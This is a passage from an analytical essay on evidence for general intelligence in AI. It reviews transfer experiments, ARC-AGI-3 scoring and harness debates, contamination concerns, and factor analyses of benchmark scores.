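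To look for changes in strategy, the researchers took 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions before reinforcement and another 16 after, and had another language model sort them by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In one programming problem, Qwen used a fast search in 8 answers and slower methods in the other 8 before training. After training, it used the fast search in all 16. About 13 per cent of the answers after training used a method absent from the 16 earlier answers to that question. These methods may not have been new to the model, since a method it used 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44 per cent of the time.

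This is good evidence that training changed the mix of strategies. The evidence that the preference spread through feature overlap is weaker. The researchers derived that step from simplified assumptions, including fixed features, and did not measure the overlap between real tasks and compare it with the changes in score. Some of the drops in score also look more like changes in habit than in reasoning. On one ToolUse question, Qwen made the right request both before and after training, but after training it went on to invent more conversation, and the grader marked the answer wrong.

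Much of this fits Thorndike's common-elements account, since shared features are a kind of common element and determine how far learning spreads. But that account, at least in its simple form, suggests that more sharing means more benefit. In the strategy model, shared features only carry over a preference for a strategy, which helps if the target task rewards that strategy. This would explain why tasks as similar as driving a manual car and driving an automatic can produce negative transfer.

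As with common elements, anyone can explain a result afterwards by assuming a suitable overlap, so predicting transfer requires measuring the overlap first. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) estimates transfer between domains from the directions in which training on each would adjust the model, much like the third measure of distance described earlier. It uses these estimates to decide what to train on next.

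### Transfer from pretraining

All these experiments add a short period of training to a pretrained model. Changing the pretraining itself has produced some of the clearest evidence of far transfer in machines.

Much of the earlier work studied whether training on computer code helps language models with other tasks. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) reviews the evidence. Some researchers credited code with improvements between versions of GPT-3, but those versions also differed in other ways. One team found that removing code from the pretraining data made a model worse at answering questions in several domains, but they did not control for the amount of data, so the smaller dataset may have caused the decline. Other studies found that code helped models keep track of changing objects, but an observational study found no benefit on tasks from cognitive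 psychology.

*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examines which properties of code affect reasoning. Its researchers made matching sets of exercises, altered some features of the code while leaving others intact, and fine-tuned models from five families on each version. This is a direct way to look for common elements. If reasoning improves only when the code keeps its logical structure, that structure is what transfers, but if scrambled code works just as well, something else must explain the improvement.

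Artificial data allow a cleaner test because researchers can make them without any facts or language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) used cellular automata, which are grids of cells where a rule determines each cell's next state based on its neighbours. Small neural networks supplied the rules. The researchers trained models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters to predict how these grids would develop, then pretrained them as usual on web text, mathematics or code.

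The early training improved the models' later predictions of text, lowering their perplexity by up to 6 per cent. Perplexity measures uncertainty. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely fragments of text, and a 6 per cent reduction would bring that figure down to 9.4. The models also learned up to 1.6 times as fast. At that rate, a model needs about 63 per cent of the usual text to reach the same level.

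For comparison, other copies of the model trained on web text or carefully selected educational text in the preliminary stage, and the automata helped more than either. This rules out the possibility that any extra training would have helped as much. Contamination isn't a plausible explanation either, since a grid of changing cells contains no test questions.

Going from grids to English is a very large change of knowledge domain by Barnett and Ceci's standards, but the two tasks may still share an element. A model has to work out the hidden rule from earlier states of a grid and apply it to predict the next one. Predicting text often requires something similar, such as picking up the pattern of a list or the conventions of an unfamiliar notation. The model would then be transferring a way of using context, which is useful for almost any text.

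Other studies report similar results. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) cites one result in which text from invented formal languages trained a billion-parameter model more effectively per token than natural language, and another in which training on data from cellular automata produced small but consistent gains on simple reasoning tasks. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that abstract data gave models abilities that ordinary text had not, and that the benefit persisted after fine-tuning. *Logic Before Language* (2026) applies the same idea to formal logical derivations.

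The gains from artificial data are modest, and figures reported as "up to" describe the best case. Lower perplexity also does not necessarily mean better reasoning. But these experiments show transfer across a wider gap than most of the reinforcement-learning studies and use a better comparison, so they deserve at least as much weight. The results are also consistent with the human evidence on long, varied schooling, although children do nothing equivalent to training on cellular automata before they learn to speak.

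### Whether small models represent large ones

The trained models in these experiments had between 400 million and 32 billion parameters, and frontier systems are probably much larger. The most direct evidence about size comes from Cheng, Hao and colleagues, who found very similar patterns of transfer at 7 and 32 billion parameters, but that range is fairly narrow, and both models came from the same family, with similar pretraining.

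Even within that range, a model's size affected whether training extended what it could do. Cheng, Hao and colleagues gave their models many attempts at each AIME problem. With 64 or more attempts, the untrained 7B model caught up with the trained one, but the untrained 32B model never did. The 7B result suggests that training had mainly made that model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

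Transfer could be stronger or weaker in frontier systems than in small models. More domains will be familiar to a larger model with broader pretraining, so its performance on logic and tables might improve with almost any training, as performance on mathematics does in small models. On the other hand, a model that already does well and answers in the right format has less room to improve, and some of the largest gains in these studies came from base models that did neither. Developers can also train on many domains at once, which avoids some of the interference that Yang and colleagues found.

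The small models are therefore a poor guide to how much a frontier system would gain in a given domain. They are more useful for showing what can go wrong in such an experiment, since random rewards, answer formats and unstable starting scores could mislead someone testing a model of any size. A frontier developer could provide the missing evidence by training two copies of a model with reinforcement learning, leaving one domain out for only one of them, and publishing both sets of scores.

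## Measuring how quickly a system learns something new

Training studies on people or models usually end with a test in which the learner gets no help and no chance to learn more. In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), the psychologists John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued that such tests miss much of what earlier learning does for a person. Outside the laboratory, someone with a new problem can usually look things up, ask a colleague, or try an idea and revise it. A graduate and a school leaver starting at the same firm might both fail a test on its work, but the employer expects the graduate to learn it sooner. Bransford and Schwartz therefore proposed asking how well earlier learning has prepared people to learn, which they called preparation for future learning.

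In one of the experiments behind the proposal, college students learned about research on memory. Some students looked for patterns in simplified data from classic experiments and then heard a lecture that explained the results. Others read and summarised a text about the same experiments before hearing the same lecture. A third group analysed the data twice and heard no lecture. About a week later, all three groups predicted the results of a new experiment. The students who had analysed the data and then heard the lecture did much better than the other two groups. Analysing the data helped students learn from the lecture, but a test straight after the analysis would have suggested that it taught them little, because those who had only analysed the data did poorly.

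Schwartz and Martin (2004) built this idea into the test. Secondary school pupils had to compare achievements measured on different scales, such as records in two different sports. Half of them tried to invent a method, mostly without success, and the other half learned a method from the teacher and practised it. In the later test, some pupils from each half were given a worked example among the earlier questions that showed how to solve a harder question later on. About 60 per cent of the pupils who had tried to invent a method and had the worked example solved that question, compared with about 30 per cent in each of the other three groups. Without the example, the two ways of teaching looked equally effective.

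The result of such a test depends on what the tester offers people to learn from. Pupils who had practised a taught method might have gained more from, for example, a hint about which formula to use. This dependence also makes the method informative, because the result shows what a learner can do with a given kind of help.

### Two learning curves

Two systems can get the same first score on a task and still learn it at very different speeds. Suppose systems A and B both score 40 per cent on their first attempt at a new task. With each further attempt, A closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap to a perfect score, and B closes 30 per cent of it. After *n* further attempts, A's score is 100 − 60 × 0.95ⁿ and B's is 100 − 60 × 0.7ⁿ.

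| Further attempts | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 43 | 58 |
| 2 | 46 | 71 |
| 5 | 54 | 90 |
| 10 | 64 | 98 |
| 20 | 78 | 100 |

A benchmark that allows one attempt would rank A and B as equal. A tester who counted the attempts needed to reach 80 per cent would find that A needs 22 more and B needs 4 more.

The task has to be new to both systems, and the tester has to decide whether simulated tries count as attempts. If a person tries a lock twenty times and a program simulates twenty tries before touching it, both have made twenty attempts when simulated tries count, but the program has made none when they don't.

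### The ARC-AGI tasks

The best-known attempt to measure speed of learning in AI is the ARC-AGI series, which François Chollet began in 2019 to go with his definition of intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring skill. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he started with Mike Knoop, now runs it. In the first two versions, a task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. For example, the rule might be to keep only the largest of several blue shapes and colour it red. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

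The tasks assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood. It includes the ideas that objects persist and can collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, and that some things pursue goals. The third version also excludes letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go".

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the versions differ.

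| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | Pairs of grids | Pairs of grids | Turn-based games |
| What the solver has to find | A rule | Several rules that combine | The controls, the rules and the goal |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes for a game |
| Score | Share of tasks solved | Share of tasks solved | Actions used, compared with people |

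*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, reports that for five years most approaches scored below 20 per cent on the first version. In 2024 the best competition entries passed 50 per cent, and OpenAI's o3, an early model trained to reason at length, did far better than earlier language models. The second version was much harder at first, and the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent on it.

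In these two versions everybody learns from the same few examples, but in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to find out what to learn from. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first are easy, and later ones combine what the player learned on earlier levels. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models over the internet, and keeps the other 55 fully private for its competition.

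The foundation accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries, although it allowed some lucky wins on the first level.

### Scoring actions against people

To set a standard, the foundation paid members of the public to play each game once, usually about ten people per game. For each level, it takes the players who finished, ranks them by the number of actions they used, and uses the middle one as the baseline. If *h* is this baseline and *a* is the number of actions the AI system used, then

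level score = min(1.15, *h* ÷ *a*)²

Suppose the middle person needed 20 actions on a level. A system that also uses 20 scores 100 per cent, one that uses 25 scores (20 ÷ 25)² = 64 per cent, and one that uses 40 scores 25 per cent. The foundation stops a run at five times the baseline, where the score would be 4 per cent. Squaring the ratio penalises systems that win by trying everything. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from making up for many poor levels. (The report gives the highest level score as 115 per cent, but the formula as printed allows 1.15², or 132 per cent.)

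Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels, scores 64 per cent on the fourth and 25 per cent on the fifth, and never finishes the sixth gets

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.64 + 5 × 0.25 + 0) ÷ 21 = 47 per cent

The total score is the average of the game scores. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so the maximum is 100 per cent and the score can't measure how far a system surpasses people.

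ARC Prize's claim in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that "Humans score 100%" is easy to misread because a game entered the benchmark if at least two people finished it, and the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who got stuck. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another, bp35. In *momom2's shortform*, a forum user compares the scoring to "p-hacking" (choosing an analysis to get the desired result) because it guarantees high human scores. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* makes a similar complaint about the second version of the benchmark and puts the human baseline there at around 50 per cent.

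These criticisms are right about the slogan, but they don't make the scale useless. A baseline drawn from people who succeeded is a reasonable target for skilled play, though a poor description of what an average person does. A system that scores 60 per cent may well be better than most of the people who took the test. The standard was even stricter at launch, when the foundation used the second-best of the ten players, as The Decoder reported. The foundation later moved to the middle player because one lucky early choice could decide the best result on a level. It says the changes to its scoring raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

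### The scores of 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the foundation tested four leading models, and all of them scored below 1 per cent. It gave them no tools and a short prompt that began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win". Each reply carried over to the next turn. The foundation later examined 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both also stayed below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

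In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games. OpenAI found this puzzling because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders traced much of the low score to the harness, the software connecting the model to the games. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, leaving only a record of moves and short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, it also deleted the oldest moves. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every turn, without the plans behind its earlier moves.

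Bigio and Sanders changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, a little less than threefold, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. They estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. A company blog, Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026), credited the harness with a roughly fivefold improvement, but it compared the 38.3 per cent with an earlier 7.8 from a different set of games.

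ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the results that the foundation published for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. By then the foundation was reporting scores under two conditions. The Standard harness lets a model write notes and carry them forward, while the Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, including retained reasoning and compaction. On the semi-private games, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation observed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them.

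The foundation released the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25 per cent, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03 per cent, and that three other teams passed 85 per cent. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 per cent. No one won the $700,000 prize for a score of 100 per cent. Faisal also gives newer results for commercial models on ARC-AGI-3.

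| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Unlike the commercial models, the competition entries have to run without internet access on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using one graphics processor for nine hours. It uses an open language model whose weights don't change in response to the test games. The model tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules, then writes confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code to files, so that it can carry on from them when its context fills up.

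These results show that AI systems can now learn unfamiliar games of this kind in about as few actions as capable people, and often in fewer. In March it was reasonable to doubt that any could. Random play can't produce such scores, and neither can exhaustive search, because it would use too many actions. The best agent in the foundation's 2025 preview relied partly on search and scored 12.58 per cent.

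But the systems are efficient only in the number of actions they take, and the score doesn't measure how much they compute between moves. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games if it played each once. The human testers received around $130 for a session of several games, plus $5 for each game they finished, so a game cost perhaps $20. Counting actions is still sensible where mistakes are serious or slow to undo, as with a robot or a chemistry experiment. Time and money may matter more where an extra action does little harm, as in most software.

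### Whether a harness is a hint or a memory

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score needed both a better model and a better memory. Astra's scores with the two harnesses were 37 points apart, and Constantin (2026) concludes, in the words of the paper's title, that *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. But similar memory settings took Sol only to 38.3 per cent, on public games that are easier than the ones on which Astra scored 99.9. And if the foundation changed its minimal harness little between July and September, the change of model alone raised the semi-private score from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

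Whether the higher score is fair depends on what the harness supplies. If it includes information about which objects matter in these games, or which strategies tend to win, the model is getting a hint, as students did when Gick and Holyoak told them that an earlier story might help. Some of the intelligence in the result then belongs to the person who wrote the harness. But a harness that only preserves what the model has worked out adds no information about the game. Human testers remembered what they were trying to do from one move to the next, and nobody regarded this as assistance. The Provider Adapter score is therefore the fairer one for a comparison with people.

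The foundation defends its stricter rule in the *ARC-AGI-3* report, arguing that a general system shouldn't need special preparation for each new task and that one minimal interface makes models from different companies comparable. ARC Prize describes the Standard harness as provider-neutral. The harness also tests a useful skill, because a model that must rely on its own notes has to judge what will be worth knowing later. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the table with this harness. The adapter scores are now so close to 100 per cent that they barely distinguish the best models.

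The report cites a harness from Duke University, built around three public games, as evidence that specially built harnesses don't generalise. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, but left it at 0.0 per cent on bp35. This is weaker evidence than the report suggests, because bp35 was the game that people finished least often. The model may have failed because the game was hard rather than because the harness suited only games like the first three.

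Harnesses that include a general method are harder to classify. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. This method is useful for almost any unfamiliar system, and it resembles what Astra did on its own. The harness reached 99 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but Zeng and colleagues used a second model to rerun every game on which the first scored below 80 and kept the higher score, while people had only one attempt at each game.

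ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several other harnesses at 99 or 100 per cent, for as little as $400. All of these scores are self-reported and come from the public games, which the harness designers could study beforehand. ARC Prize has released its own harness that scores 100 per cent on those games by replaying human moves. A harness that contains no knowledge of particular games should do about as well on games its designers have never seen, allowing for differences in difficulty, but only private games can test this.

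ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, which came first among the competition's June winners, found that hand-built tools made its model worse, and that letting the model write its own code as it went worked better.

### How far practice on similar puzzles helped

A model might also need few actions because it has practised on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes that something like this happened, "either incidentally or intentionally", with the first two versions. It had kept the test tasks private, but they were so like the public ones that a developer could generate and solve huge numbers of similar tasks, leaving a model little to work out during the test.

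The evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI files store colours as numbers, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor what colour each number stands for. Gemini's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC-AGI does, so the model's training data included the format. This doesn't show how much the exposure helped, because knowing the colour code doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule, and Gemini could have learned the code from web pages about the benchmark. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concludes more broadly that the reasoning of frontier models "remains fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", and calls the result a new form of contamination.

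In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) tested this sort of practice on three small models, using programs that each generate endless puzzles with one underlying rule. After training, the models could solve many new puzzles from the same programs, but accuracy fell sharply when the grids were larger or smaller than in training, even though the rule was the same. This suggests that practice helps models of this size mainly with close variants, so it would raise a benchmark score only if it covered the benchmark densely. A frontier developer can afford such coverage, but a frontier model may also learn more from each puzzle, and these experiments can't show which matters more.

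With ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to prevent this by making the private games differ from the public ones. One competitor said that testing on the public games was a poor guide to leaderboard results, which suggests the foundation partly succeeded. The foundation also checked whether any two games were too alike, using the test of whether one program could solve both and be no more than half the combined length of two separate programs.

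This is a practical way to look for common elements, but the threshold is lenient. Suppose two games each need a 400-line program, for a total of 800 lines. The foundation would reject the pair only if a joint program needed 400 lines or fewer, so the two solutions would have to share all their code. If they shared 300 lines, the joint program would have 500, only 37.5 per cent fewer than the two separate programs, and the games would count as distinct. The benchmark could therefore contain many games whose solutions largely overlap.

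Developers have also known the format since July 2025, when the foundation released three public games as a preview, so they can build lookalike games as well as lookalike grids. The foundation acknowledges a small risk that the semi-private games will leak, because it sends them to the companies' servers. The score counts experience gained within a game but not before it, so it covers only part of what Chollet's definition requires. Some systems rely much less on earlier learning because they do not use a pretrained language model. *ARC Prize 2025* describes competitive systems of this kind with only 7 million parameters, and Faisal reports that one with 76 million scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

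Practice doesn't necessarily discredit a high score, though. If playing many different games teaches a model how to explore, form a theory and test it efficiently, then the practice has prepared it to learn, which is what Bransford and Schwartz hoped education would do. People also arrive with years of experience with puzzles and video games, and most of the foundation's testers played several of its games in one session. The important question is how far the preparation extends. A developer could find out by training two copies of a model, including lookalike games in the training of only one, and then giving both copies the private games and some unfamiliar tasks in a very different format, such as operating undocumented laboratory software. If the practised copy learned faster only in the games, its advantage would be specific to them.

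### Whether the learning lasts

Within a game, learning lasts from one level to the next. Later levels depend on rules learned in earlier ones, so a system that forgot them after each level could not come close to 100 per cent. A person who has finished one of these games will probably remember something of it a week later. A language model's weights stay fixed, so it will start the same game again as a beginner unless someone saves its notes and supplies them again.

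The test doesn't cover this, because people and systems play each game only once. Psychologists have a simple measure that would. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus studied memory by learning lists of syllables and later relearning them, and calculated how much effort the first learning had saved:

savings = (effort the first time − effort the second time) ÷ effort the first time

If a player needs 60 actions to finish a level and 24 when returning to it a week later, the savings are 60 per cent. The foundation already estimates the fewest actions a player who fully understands each game would need, and that minimum limits how much anyone could save. A model without its earlier notes should save nothing, apart from chance variation, and one with its notes might save more than a person because stored files don't fade as human memory does.

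Testing transfer between games would be more informative still. A tester could let a system play one game and take notes, then let it use those notes in a second game that shares a mechanic with the first. A copy that had first played an unrelated game would serve as the active control. If the first copy needed fewer actions in the second game than the control, its experience had prepared it to learn something new. Keeping every note would not guarantee this result, because the system would have to find the relevant one among thousands while playing a game that might look nothing like the first.

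## Reading scores from many benchmarks together

Most developers publish a dozen or more benchmark scores with each new model. To check the third claim of generality, that abilities rise and fall together, researchers put these scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The methods for reading the table come from research on intelligence tests.

### How researchers extract a general factor

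The British psychologist Charles Spearman described the positive manifold in 1904 and proposed that a single quantity, *g*, explained it. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, one dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores.

The simplest way to find that dimension is principal component analysis. The researcher first puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Each test then has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so *K* tests have a total variance of *K*. A program then finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most across the people or models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its share is its variance divided by *K*. If every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, all the weights are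 equal and

share of the first component = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *K*

Five tests that all correlate with one another at 0.82 give a share of (1 + 4 × 0.82) ÷ 5, or about 86 per cent. Five unrelated tests give 20 per cent, so a share is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests.

Many researchers prefer factor analysis, which first sets aside whatever a test doesn't share with the others, such as luck or a quirk of its format. They then report the factor's share of the common variation, which is not directly comparable with a share of the total variation. To decide how many dimensions to keep, they often use parallel analysis, which generates random tables of the same size and keeps only the dimensions larger than nearly all of those in the random tables.

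None of these steps shows why the scores correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary, which almost everyone accepts, from *g* as a real capacity that causes the correlation, which many psychologists reject.

### General factors in AI benchmarks

Much of this work on AI starts from a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac. They found an average correlation of 0.73 among twelve tests taken by 591 language models, according to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026). They suggested calling what the tests had in common "achievement", because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

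Later analyses used other collections of models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 open models on 19 types of question from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of puzzles and reading tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used the scores of 156 models from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Zhu used the same firm's leaderboard from 6 July 2026 and counted a model at two reasoning settings as two entries.

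| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variation |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of common variation |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

All five found a dominant dimension, and it was larger than the one in people. The models ranged from small, old ones to the best of their time, and scores correlate highly in a group that varies so widely, so the larger dimension doesn't mean that models are more general than people. A school that gave the same tests to pupils aged 5 to 18 would also find that nearly all the scores correlated, because older pupils generally do better.

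*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also examines change over time, using four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variance among models released up to February 2023, 92 per cent in the following year, 80 per cent in mid-2024 and 64 per cent from September 2024. The paper links the later fall to the arrival of reasoning models, which improved more in some areas than in others.

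However, the periods contain only 3, 8, 7 and 4 models. Three models can differ from one another in at most two independent ways, so even random scores on four tests would give a first component of roughly 70 per cent on average, or roughly 60 per cent with four models. The results for the first and last periods are therefore close to what chance would produce, and the paper calls its results provisional. The remaining finding, the fall from 92 to 80 per cent between the second and third periods, is based on 15 models.

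The paper's claim that general ability masks specialised abilities has a similar problem. After the first component was subtracted from five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. When five tests have equal weights and equal correlations, the average afterwards has to be −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and short programming tasks at 0.53, so these pairs may share something beyond the general factor.

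A general factor also depends on which tests people include. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models an image version of Raven's matrices, a classic reasoning test in which the solver completes a pattern of shapes. The models' scores hardly correlated with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks (*r* = 0.09). If common benchmarks mostly test similar text tasks, a strong factor among them is weak evidence about other abilities. With only ten models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

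### Size, release date and spending

A general factor among models could reflect one shared ability, or something that makes models better at many separate things, such as their size, their release date, or how much their developers spent on every kind of training.

In Kearns's data, larger models scored higher on the dominant factor, and removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the correlation but leaves much of it unexplained. Kearns describes the dominant factor as a proxy for size and reports that it disappears in a model of the data that includes size. But that model also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the limit at 100 per cent. When Kearns rescaled the scores without including size, the dominant factor also disappeared, and the two largest factors held 41 and 37 per cent of the common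 variation. The factor therefore seems to have disappeared because of the rescaling, not because size was included.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed individual answers on six benchmarks from over 4,000 models on the same leaderboard. The best description of the answers combined a general factor with a smaller factor for each benchmark. Models ten times larger scored about one unit higher on the general factor. Size made little difference to most of the benchmark-specific factors, except the one for MMLU-Pro, which tests a lot of knowledge.

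Models set up to follow instructions in a chat format scored much higher on the factor specific to instruction-following and lower on the one specific to MuSR, the benchmark that includes murder mysteries. Hardy and colleagues suggest that tuning for one may harm the other, though the chat format could also have affected the MuSR answers. Many of the models are variants of a few base models, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,000 independent cases.

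The sizes of the leading commercial models are mostly secret, so researchers adjust for release date instead. In Zhu's data, date accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. Adjusting for it lowered the factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the confidence interval for this drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so the drop may not be real. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the same adjustment lowered the share from 90 to 77 per cent. Date stands in for the additional data, additional computation and better training methods behind newer models, so adjusting for it removes real progress along with everything else that changed.

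Spending alone can produce a general factor among unrelated skills. Suppose five companies each build separate programs for translation, chess and coding, and sell them as a single system. The programs share no code or data. Each company divides its spending equally among its three programs, and luck affects each result.

| System | Spent on each program ($ million) | Translation | Chess | Coding |
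|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 28 | 15 | 22 |
| B | 2 | 31 | 45 | 27 |
| C | 3 | 42 | 50 | 62 |
| D | 4 | 61 | 55 | 57 |
| E | 5 | 88 | 85 | 82 |

Each pair of skills correlates at about 0.90, so the first component explains (1 + 2 × 0.90) ÷ 3, or about 93 per cent, of the variance. By the usual standards, this is a very strong general factor. But if company A spends another $4 million on chess, its chess score may rise to 85 while its translation score stays at 28 and its coding score at 22.

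Developers prepare their models more for some benchmarks than for others, which seems to weaken the correlations between benchmark scores. When Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave models the same practice before each test, the models' rankings became more similar across benchmarks. Preparation for particular tests is therefore unlikely to have created the general factor. Differences in overall spending could still have created it, since equal practice before each test doesn't remove them.

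### Thomson and mutualism

Psychologists have argued over similar explanations for a century. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed that a general factor can arise without a general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent elements and each test draws on a random 800 of them. Any two tests will share about 640 elements. If all elements count equally, their correlation is about 640 ÷ 800, or 0.8. If each test draws on only 300, two tests share about 90, and the correlation falls to about 0.3.

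Thomson's theory resembles Thorndike's theory of common elements, but it explains differences between people instead of the effects of training. It also suits language models well, because most benchmarks require a model to understand English, follow instructions, keep track of several facts and answer in the right form. Scores on different benchmarks would therefore correlate even if each of these were a separate skill.

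A newer account, mutualism, comes from a 2006 paper by the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues. They proposed that abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow. A child who reads well meets more new words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. Suppose a child's reading would reach level *a* without any help from vocabulary, and vocabulary would reach level *b* without any help from reading. If each also gains half of the other's final level, then

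reading = (*a* + 0.5*b*) ÷ 0.75

vocabulary = (*b* + 0.5*a*) ÷ 0.75

Even if *a* and *b* are unrelated and vary equally across children, the final levels of reading and vocabulary will correlate at 0.8.

The two examples give the same correlation as a shared ability could, but these accounts differ on the effects of training. In the mutualism example, a lesson that raises *a* by 3 points eventually raises reading by 4 points and vocabulary by 2. In Thomson's account, training on one test helps with another only if it improves the elements they share. In the five-company example, training one program never helps another. A researcher can't determine which of these is true from any table of scores, because the table doesn't record what happens when somebody changes only one ability.

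### Why correlation is not evidence of transfer

Research on people shows that correlations can be badly misleading as evidence of transfer. Scores on different mental tests correlate strongly across individuals, yet training one skill rarely improves the others, as the working-memory studies found.

These results are also evidence against a strong version of mutualism, at least in adults over a period of a few weeks. They are weaker evidence about childhood, when abilities have years to affect one another.

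Similarly, if models that score well in mathematics also score well in law, it doesn't follow that training a model on mathematics will improve its legal work. The experiments that trained models in one domain and tested them in another are much better evidence of transfer, and their results varied widely with the domain and the model. Any of those results is compatible with a high correlation between models' scores in the two domains.

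### Predicting benchmarks that a model hasn't taken

The best reply is that a general factor can be useful whatever causes it. A company that wants to predict how well a model will handle contracts may not care why contract scores correlate with mathematics scores, as long as they do.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, provide good support for this view. They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions, which came from 163 tasks in 27 datasets. They then used item response theory, a method that examiners use to put people who answered different questions on one scale. In its basic form,

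probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

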